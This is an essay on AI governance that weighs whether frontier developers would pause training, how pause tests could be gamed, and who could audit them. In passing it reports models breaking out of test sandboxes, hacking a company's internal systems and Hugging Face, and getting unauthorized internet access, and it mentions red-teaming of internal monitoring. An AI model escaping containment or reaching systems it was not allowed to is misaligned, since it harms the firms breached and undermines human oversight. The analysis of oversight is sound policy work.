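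The following weeks mostly supported that view. Astra came out on September 3. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that on September 8 OpenAI announced that a more capable, unreleased model had found a proof for a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Despite the pause, OpenAI had a stronger model within two weeks of restarting its large run. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) recounts that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 the day after disclosing its pauses. Both companies may have launched later than they had hoped, but outsiders can't tell because neither gave an earlier target date.

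The outside reviews don't help much in verifying the pause, because they were about the incidents. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood, an AI safety research group, to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That week ended before the pause began. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to their account in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In that time they could learn a lot about how the models behaved, but their task didn't include checking which training runs had stopped.

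METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. Anthropic gave METR eight weeks, which the two can extend, along with records from outside the period of the incidents and permission for employees to share confidential information. But the agreement is still about the incidents, so outsiders know the length and scope of both pauses only from the companies' own accounts. I see no particular reason to doubt those accounts, because hundreds of employees would know if they were false, but a log of which runs stopped and when would have been easy for METR to check.

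### A forced suspension, and the other developers

Anthropic also suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 under US export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Willing and unwilling developers would both obey a legal restriction, so compliance has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and is almost no evidence of willingness. The suspension did test ability, because a company that suspends a model has to cut off customers and business partners who already use it, and cope with the complaints and lost sales. Anthropic would now find it hard to argue that it couldn't withdraw a dangerous model. The suspension is weaker evidence that the company can pause training, because stopping a training run is a different job from withdrawing a finished model.

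Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are harder to assess. Meta reported that its models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On September 2, Nolan called Anthropic the second leading developer to reveal a training pause, so the other three had apparently not announced one by then. That is only weak evidence that they didn't stop anything, because Anthropic didn't disclose its own pause until August 31.

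### Why did they stop?

Security repairs explain much of what happened. OpenAI had learned that its models could break out of its test environments, and they had broken into its internal systems and another company's. A firm in that position would stop the affected work and fix the holes, if only to protect its property and avoid lawsuits. Suppose 95% of developers willing to pause and 85% of unwilling ones would have stopped some training for two weeks after such a breach. An observer who had thought there was a 40% chance that OpenAI was willing to pause would then raise that estimate to about 43%.

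Anthropic had somewhat less need for repairs. Its reported incidents happened in an outside partner's test environment where someone had mistakenly left internet access open, and the company wrote that its own internal security hadn't contributed. The simplest fix was to close that access, but Anthropic also paused RL environments inside the company, and it later acknowledged that some of its measures exceeded what the incidents strictly required. Its summer pause is therefore slightly better evidence of willingness to pause than OpenAI's two-week pause. But OpenAI had just shown that models could escape a sealed sandbox, so Anthropic also had a selfish reason to check its own sandboxes.

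Embarrassment plausibly explains the timing. Both companies acted after incidents that made headlines, and OpenAI had missed warnings. One of its teams saw a model getting unauthorized internet access in late May, nearly two months before the company connected its models to the breach. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator whom many people believe to be an OpenAI researcher, called the pauses a possible success for the July letter on pacing, but added, "Next time let's do it proactively." A desire for publicity fits poorly with the companies' secrecy, however. Neither gave a full account of its pause while it was happening, and Anthropic told nobody outside the company about its February rollback for six months.

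Staff pressure may have mattered more at OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. The company had already lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two other people who had led safety or alignment work. If employees can make a company pause by threatening to leave, they might do it again at the next trigger. But that would depend on who still worked there, and some of the people most likely to press for a halt had already left.

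Both companies also expected to sell shares to the public. A second breach just before a listing could severely hurt the share price, so a few weeks of caution might make sense on financial grounds alone. Once a company is listed, the same financial motive could discourage a long halt, because shareholders would see the lost growth in every quarterly report. Some online commenters suggested more cynically that OpenAI wanted an excuse for disappointing its investors. Others answered that the pause could hardly explain OpenAI's weak results, which came before it.

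These motives probably operated together, and outsiders can't separate them from blog posts. It's more useful to ask which would be present at the next trigger. Real concern about the danger would be present, and staff pressure might be too, but the need for urgent repairs, which probably did the most to bring about OpenAI's two-week pause, might be absent.

The August 7 finding shows how much the circumstances matter. In a quiet year, the same finding would have been strong evidence that OpenAI was willing to pause. Suppose that 60% of willing developers would have made it then, but only 15% of unwilling ones. An observer's estimate that OpenAI was willing would rise from 40% to 73%. But OpenAI was under intense scrutiny that August, and denying the danger could have looked reckless if Astra had later caused harm. If that raised the figures to 70% and 45%, the estimate would rise only to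 51%. These percentages are invented, but I think the second pair is closer to the truth.

### What outside observers made of it

Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, saw OpenAI's pause as a good sign and a possible guide for handling later concerns. In her view, what matters is whether developers give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, rather than whether they pause for a fixed period. This test is sensible, because a two-week pause that fixes the problem is better than a six-month one that doesn't, but it is hard for outsiders to apply. OpenAI described the kinds of controls it added but didn't publish the exact standard its large run had to meet, so observers can't tell whether three weeks was enough.

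Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee who wanted predictable and verifiable pacing, also welcomed the pauses as a first step. But he also told Nolan that the companies needed to use the time to put serious preventive controls in place, which "still seem to be missing." If he is right, both companies restarted too early. The companies would reply that they had added isolation and real-time monitoring, and Anthropic's new monitor does block an action before it happens.

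thezvi gave both companies credit for what seemed like good decisions about threats and releases. But the newsletter no longer takes their safety documents literally. It expects a developer to change or ignore a threshold that its model crosses in a way that seems harmless, and to act as if a threshold applied when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below it. It would prefer companies to honor thresholds even when they think a case shouldn't count.

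The events of 2026 fit that description fairly well. Anthropic paused some training although no threshold in its framework required it. OpenAI did less than a literal reading of "halt further development" would require, though arguably enough to meet the rule's purpose. In both cases the executives relied on their own judgment about the danger. Anyone trying to predict the next pause should therefore look more at who those executives are, and what they think is dangerous, than at the wording of a framework.

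### What a harder trigger would test

In 2026, engineers knew how to make the repairs, which were to isolate a workload, cut off its internet access and add monitoring, and they could estimate how long the work would take. A harder case would be a pause whose restart condition nobody knows how to meet. Altman said in August that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment." If the company had to prove that a model was free of misalignment before training could continue, the pause might last for months without any sign of progress. Freedman similarly told Axios that the length of these efforts would depend on market pressures and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company.

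The length of a pause would also affect the decision. OpenAI held its large run for 21 days after the Astra finding. A six-month pause would last nearly nine times as long and could span several of a rival's launches. In 2026, the two leading companies happened to stop some of their work in the same few weeks, so neither had to let the other pull ahead for long. It would be a better test if one of them reached a trigger alone, with its next product nearly finished and no breach to repair.

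What triggers a pause also matters. In early September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern," and raised serious unresolved safety questions about systems that can help build their successors. That brings the threshold for AI self-improvement closer. A company that paused at that threshold would have to give up the tool that was speeding up its research when the tool was most valuable. Moving the work to a safer cluster wouldn't be enough.

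OpenAI's leaders have said they want shared limits before that point. But as The Rundown AI noted, the essay its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in September did not specify a numerical trigger for a pause or how long one would last. The essay therefore gives outsiders nothing specific to compare with OpenAI's later conduct.

A long pause might also put a company in conflict with its own government, which the short pauses didn't do. On September 8, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "we can't pause" because China wouldn't. If a developer stopped for months despite such opposition, that would be far stronger evidence of willingness than anything either company did in 2026. If it kept training, it could say the government had wanted it to, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether the government had changed the company's mind or only given it an excuse.

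## Which tests tell developers apart, and which can be gamed?

Government opposition gives an unwilling developer an excuse for not pausing when a real trigger occurs. Before then, it would rather pass any test outsiders set, and it will look for the easiest way to do so. Gaming a test means passing it in a way unrelated to the quality being tested.

Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests is the best-known example from another industry. American regulators measured car exhaust in a laboratory, where each car ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect the test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and to run their pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The company sold about 11 million cars with the software.

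Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 models.

Volkswagen could cheat because it knew exactly what the test looked like, and outsiders caught it by measuring at a time it hadn't prepared for. Tests of AI developers can also catch them unprepared. The threat to block sales is harder to copy, because AI companies don't routinely need an American regulator's approval to release a model.

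### The cheapest way to pass each test

A company can pass a live drill at almost no cost if it chooses the date, because chips sometimes stand idle between training runs while engineers prepare data or replace faulty hardware. The one-day drill described earlier would cost about $1.7 million in the middle of a run, but close to zero in an idle week. An outsider can prevent this by drawing the date at random, but an honest company then risks a halt in its worst week. If a halt would be very damaging on ten days in a six-month period, a random date has about a 5% chance of landing on one of them. Organizers could allow one postponement and publicly report if the company uses it.

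The company can also stop the chosen run and give its chips to another one. An auditor could catch this with a compute log, a record of which chips worked on which job, kept as the jobs run and checked against the electricity bill. Honest companies have good reason to dislike such logs, because rivals could learn from them how large a company's runs are and when they will finish. Showing the log only to an auditor reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the auditor could be hacked. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported that attackers had stolen one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

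A company can easily game a halting plan by leaving the restart conditions undefined. It can then stop on Friday, restart on Monday, and truthfully say that it followed its plan. Outsiders could ask for a minimum pause length instead. But if a company with 20,000 idle chips fixes the problem in a week, a 30-day minimum makes it wait another 23 days, which costs about $33 million at $3 per chip per hour. Executives who expect that cost have a reason to deny that the conditions for a pause have been met.

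Requiring an outsider to approve the restart avoids the wasted weeks. The honest company then has to trust the outsider's competence, and it loses time if the outsider is slow.

A developer can game a forecast of whether it will pause under some condition by declaring the condition met only when it is ready to pause. Leaving that decision to a judge chosen in advance prevents this. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, includes a version in which a single auditor evaluates the models of several developers, who all agree to pause certain work if any model fails. No developer can then pick a more lenient judge, and forecasters can compare companies by the same standard.

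Under that arrangement, the auditor's mistakes would force honest developers to pause. If five companies each submit four safe models a year, and the auditor wrongly fails 5% of them, the companies can expect about one needless pause a year, and all five would have to stop each time. Companies would much more readily accept a judge who only settled forecasts and could not order a pause.

Activations leave room for gaming because the developer controls when it finishes testing. If results in March suggest that a model needs stronger safeguards, the company can order more tests until the safeguards are ready in May, then announce the finding and the launch together. The date log proposed earlier would reveal the wait. The company might also register a launch date it never expected to meet, so that an ordinary delay looks costly. The auditor could compare that date with advertising bookings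 and promises to customers. This check takes up some of an honest company's time and may bring it under suspicion when a launch slips for ordinary reasons, as often happens.

The easiest way to fake a pause is probably to stop work that was due to stop anyway. A company can announce a pause in a run that its engineers had already decided to abandon, or postpone a run whose chips haven't arrived. Researchers can also spend the pause designing the next run, so the company loses little time. In an online discussion of what a responsible developer would look like, two participants agreed that a pause has to stop progress in capabilities, not just training.

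Outsiders could refuse to count a pause unless it costs the company some minimum amount. To measure the cost, an auditor would multiply the number of chips by the length of the pause in hours and the hourly price per chip, then subtract the value of any other work the chips did in that time. If a company stops a run on 20,000 chips for two weeks but moves 16,000 of them to another run, the pause costs about $4 million instead of $20 million. A minimum of 1% of yearly spending on computing would equal the cost of stopping every chip for about three and a half days.

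This rule penalizes an honest company that finds a cheap solution, because the company would have to waste money to get credit. Treating chips lent to safety research as idle would reduce the waste, but it would probably lead to disputes about what counts as safety research.

### Who could check?

Most of these countermeasures need an outsider with good access to the company. After the Hugging Face incident, METR said independent investigators should be able to run the models involved, see complete records and interview staff, according to The Decoder. A full investigation could take weeks or months. Verifying a pause should be easier. An auditor with a compute log, a list of runs and a few interviews could probably do it in days.

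OpenAI kept much tighter control when it let METR and Redwood investigate. According to METR's report on the incident, OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could redact any nonpublic information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned remedies. The original plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI later invited the team back twice to see more data.

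METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. To their credit, the investigators also disclosed that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting and redacting. They stand by their conclusions, but any checker that a company can shut out has the same reason to soften its report.

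Anthropic wrote that it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary for its investigation. Before METR had finished anything, Anthropic was gathering records to hand over and found a set that its own search had missed, which revealed another incident. Preparing for an outside check can therefore help an honest company find its own mistakes.

METR has also shown that it will criticize a company that gives it access. In a review published in May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR later published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's next risk report, so the criticism evidently didn't end the arrangement.

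METR's methods still depend heavily on developers' good faith. For a 2025 review of Anthropic's work on sabotage risks, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. It acknowledged that it had to take many claims on trust, and that its current practices wouldn't hold up against a developer trying to game the review. A log checked against electricity use would be harder to fake than an interview.

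Governments, too, often rely on developers to grant access voluntarily. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic didn't give Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute before the model's release on September 1. Comparable American organizations reportedly got access. The British government replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's Astra before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic gave no public explanation.

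British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist along with the US government, which had restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models that June. The institute had reported an Anthropic model's misconduct a month earlier, but there is no evidence of retaliation. One missed test is weak evidence about Anthropic, but better evidence that voluntary testing is an unreliable check. An institute that depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth," said Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner quoted by TNW.

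A body with legal powers could avoid this problem. In a Common Dreams article, two experts, Arnold and Llerena, argued that no American agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face incident. They wanted a federal body that could compel documents and testimony. Congress can already do that. IAPP reported that Senator Josh Hawley had written to OpenAI about a planned subcommittee investigation and asked it to answer 16 questions by October 1. A committee can investigate a pause afterward, but it isn't equipped to pick random dates for drills or read compute logs every week.

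### Would employees report a sham test?

Employees may notice a sham pause that auditors miss. Suppose 200 employees know that a pause is a sham, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them reports it is then 87%. If fear of dismissal reduces each person's chance to 0.2%, the chance of at least one report falls to 33%.

The number of people who know matters just as much. Hundreds of engineers would notice if training continued during an announced halt, but perhaps only ten executives would know that the halted run was due to end that week anyway. If each of them had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of any report would be only about 10%. Employees are therefore more likely to expose a developer that keeps training during an announced pause than one that schedules the pause for when a run was ending anyway.

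OpenAI's dismissal of three safety staff members, which became public on October 1, 2026, is directly relevant to the fear of reporting. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, Mikita Balesni also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the incident, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

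OpenAI says the three broke its rules. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information." It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." OpenAI hasn't published details of the violations.

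The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, but not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. He says this communication was his job. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In a joint letter, the researchers denied leaking concerns about Astra to a news outlet and worried that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or limiting auditors' access.

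Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true, since someone can break a rule about handling information while doing valuable safety work. Without a public explanation of the dismissals, an engineer who suspects that a drill was a sham may not know which conversations with an auditor are safe, and is therefore less likely to report it, even if every dismissal was justified.

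The fear expressed in the letter about METR hasn't clearly come true. On October 22, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several. But they may have done the work before the dismissals.

Employees can also resign and speak out. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could become too powerful to control. Coxon was due to testify the following month before the New York City Council, whose speaker had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Former employees can describe how a company makes decisions, but they won't know whether a drill held after they leave is genuine.

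California's SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers or violations of the law. A sham voluntary drill might be neither, so an employee who reported one might not be protected. The agreement for a drill should therefore let any employee speak to the auditor in confidence, and forbid the company to punish anyone for doing so. Anthropic's agreement with METR already lets employees share confidential information. An honest company that accepts such a clause loses some control over its secrets, and would need written rules on what employees may disclose. Those rules would protect both sides in a dispute like OpenAI's.

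### Ranking the tests

The table gives estimates of how often each of the four kinds of developer would pass each of eight tests if the countermeasures were in place. All the numbers are judgments, not measurements. The willingness ratio compares developers that are able and willing to pause with those that are able but unwilling, because these two kinds are the hardest to tell apart. The ability ratio compares willing developers that can carry out a pause with willing ones that can't.

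| Test, and what counts as a pass | Willing and able | Willing, unable | Able, unwilling | Neither | Ratio for willingness | Ratio for ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt of unknown length, up to three weeks: leaders accept it and don't pull out | 60% | 45% | 10% | 8% | 6 | 1.3 |
| Late safeguards: the company delays the release and keeps the rule unchanged | 70% | 50% | 15% | 10% | 4.7 | 1.4 |
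| Halting plan: an outsider approves restarts, and any weakening takes six months | 50% | 35% | 15% | 10% | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Forecasts with a fixed judge: outsiders put a 30-day pause at 60% or more | 60% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Lower-tier activation: safeguards are ready for the launch | 95% | 60% | 80% | 45% | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| One-day halt on a random date: the compute log shows a full stop | 90% | 30% | 80% | 25% | 1.1 | 3 |
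| Security breach: the company pauses some training for two weeks | 95% | 70% | 85% | 60% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Published promise to pause, with no restart conditions | 90% | 85% | 85% | 80% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The one-day halt is one of the weakest tests of willingness but by far the best test of ability. The halt of unknown length tests willingness well but ability poorly, because it counts only the leaders' decision and not how cleanly the engineers carry it out. Willingness and ability can't be separated completely, because some willing developers would still pull out when they ran short of money.

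The estimates for able but unwilling developers are the least certain, because they depend on how well the countermeasures work. If such a developer could schedule the long halt for an idle period, its chance of passing might rise from 10% to 40%, and the ratio would fall from 6 to 1.5. A demanding test without an independently chosen date and a log may therefore be no better than a set of forecasts.

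### Why observers can't simply multiply the ratios

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that a developer is willing to pause, then sees it pass three tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the tests are independent, the observer can double the starting odds of 0.67 three times, which gives odds of about 5.3, or a probability of 84%. If all three tests measure the same thing, the second and third add no information, so the odds double only once, to 1.33, or a probability of 57%.

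Suppose 80 of 100 willing developers and 40 of 100 unwilling ones pass a test. If they have the same chances of passing each of two more tests, whatever their earlier results, about 51 willing developers and 6 unwilling ones will pass all three, a ratio of about 8 to 1. But if the 40 unwilling developers passed because they had spare chips, and the other tests also favor companies with spare chips, the same 40 will pass again. If the same 80 willing developers do too, the ratio will still be 2 to 1 after three tests.

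Real tests fall somewhere in between. The weight of a second pass depends on how much likelier it was from a willing developer than from an unwilling one, given that both had already passed the first test. If a pass is 1.3 times as likely from the willing developer on the second test, and again on the third, the observer in the example ends up at 69%.

A rich company with well-organized engineers could activate safeguards on time, stop for a day and pause briefly after a breach without being willing to give up anything important. Observers should treat passes on those three tests in the table as little more than one. OpenAI's two-week pause and the delay to its largest RL run both followed the Hugging Face incident, so they aren't separate evidence that OpenAI would stop without an incident.

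Failures overlap in the same way. A critic who counts one revised framework as a broken promise, a failed plan and a loss of transparency has counted the same decision three times.

### What the public record supports

No frontier developer has a public result for either kind of drill in the table. Most of what outsiders know comes from events that the companies didn't arrange as tests.

| Developer | Evidence of willingness | Evidence against | Main gap |
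|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Kept Mythos Preview off the general market for nine weeks; paused some training | Dropped its promise to pause alone; narrowed a security standard just before a launch | A long halt with no breach to repair |
| OpenAI | Announced that Astra might be Critical and stopped some work on it | Dropped its planned drills; explained a narrower reading of a safeguard rule only at launch | A long halt with no breach to repair |
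| Google DeepMind | Disclosed two early warnings | No clear failure | Any costly decision |
| Meta | Promises to stop development in narrow cases | Declined to sign the European code | Any costly decision |
| xAI | Almost none | Promises only that it "may" shut down a system | Any costly decision |
| Moonshot | Gave up some hacking ability in a new model | No clear failure | Any pause or delay |

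The strongest evidence that Anthropic is willing to pause is that it withheld Mythos Preview. If 50% of willing developers and 30% of unwilling ones would have done the same, given the publicity and partners it attracted, the likelihood ratio is about 1.7. Anthropic's late change to its security standard had an estimated ratio of 0.6. Multiplying the two gives about 1, so an observer who started with a 40% probability that Anthropic was willing to pause would still be at 40%.

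The result for OpenAI is nearly the same. Its finding on Astra had an estimated ratio of about 1.6, given the scrutiny that August. If its narrower reading of the safeguard rule also has a ratio of 0.6, the observer ends at 38%. The difference between the two companies is far too small to be meaningful. A more forgiving ratio of 0.8 for both rule changes would put Anthropic at 47% and OpenAI at 45%. After two years, the public record gives someone who began with no strong opinion little reason to change their estimate. But it is evidence that both companies can carry out at least a partial pause, since both have now stopped some training and restarted it.

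Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have mostly not been tested. A developer that refuses a test requiring a real sacrifice has failed it, and an observer's estimate of the chance that it would pause should fall from 40% to about 23%. If nobody asked the developer to take the test, the estimate should stay at 40%. Treating Google DeepMind's missing tests as refusals would wrongly lower its estimate by 17 percentage points. Meta and xAI have done worse on easy tests. Meta's refusal to sign the European code and xAI's vague wording count somewhat against them, though legal caution could explain either.

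Marking companies down only for documented failures would also be a mistake. Outsiders know more about the faults of companies that let them in, so this would reward secrecy. Apart from the Hugging Face investigation, METR's *Updates* list seven reviews and evaluations of Anthropic between October 2025 and November 2026, three of OpenAI, and none of the other four companies in the table.

The remedy is to invite every developer to take the same test and publish the answers, so that a refusal also counts as evidence. If 80% of developers willing to pause and 50% of unwilling ones would accept, a refusal is 0.4 times as likely from a willing developer as from an unwilling one. An observer who had put the chance that a developer is willing at 40% would then lower it to 21% after a refusal.

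Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, provides a different kind of evidence. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. As a result, the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The removal may count as a costly signal because Moonshot accepted a weaker product and other developers could see how much weaker it was.

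Moonshot gave up little, however. The previous model had scored 33%, so the company could still advertise a huge improvement. A reputation for caution might also help it sell abroad, which would appeal to an unwilling developer too. And changing the training data doesn't require a company to stop or delay anything. Willing developers might be slightly more likely to do it, perhaps 40% of them against 32% of unwilling ones. With that ratio of 1.25, the observer's probability that Moonshot is willing rises to 45%.

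Moonshot would then rank above OpenAI, and above Anthropic unless the observer were forgiving about rule changes, mainly because outsiders have seen Moonshot make only one relevant decision. Since that one good result is its whole record, its 45% should have a wider range of uncertainty.

Moonshot also published the model's weights on November 4, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Anyone with enough skill and computing power can now try to train the missing abilities back in. Moonshot can't withdraw the copies, though it could still pause work on a successor. A developer that publishes weights therefore needs to make its safety decision before release.

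### The smallest set of tests

One pass-or-fail test can divide developers into only two groups, so telling four types apart takes at least two tests. The best pair in the table is the one-day halt on a random date, which mostly measures ability, and the halt of unknown length, which mostly measures willingness. An auditor would need the compute log for both halts. For the earlier example of a 20,000-chip run, the two together would cost up to about $32 million.

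The table shows which of the four types of developer is most likely after each combination of test results. It assumes that an observer initially considers the types equally likely, and that the test results are independent of each other for any given type.

| One-day halt | Halt of unknown length | Most likely type | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Willing and able | 70% |
| Pass | Fail | Able but unwilling | 49% |
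| Fail | Pass | Willing but unable | 69% |
| Fail | Fail | Neither | 53% |

Two tests are enough to rank the correct type as most likely in every case, but not enough to be sure of it. The result is hardest to interpret when a developer passes the short halt and refuses the long one. Such a developer still has a 24% chance of being both willing and able to pause, because many sincere companies would consider leaving chips idle for three weeks a poor use of money.

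Outsiders could then wait until the company's safeguards are late for a launch. If the company delays the launch without weakening the rule, "willing and able to pause" becomes the most likely type, at 54%. If it goes ahead, the probability that it is able but unwilling rises to 61%.
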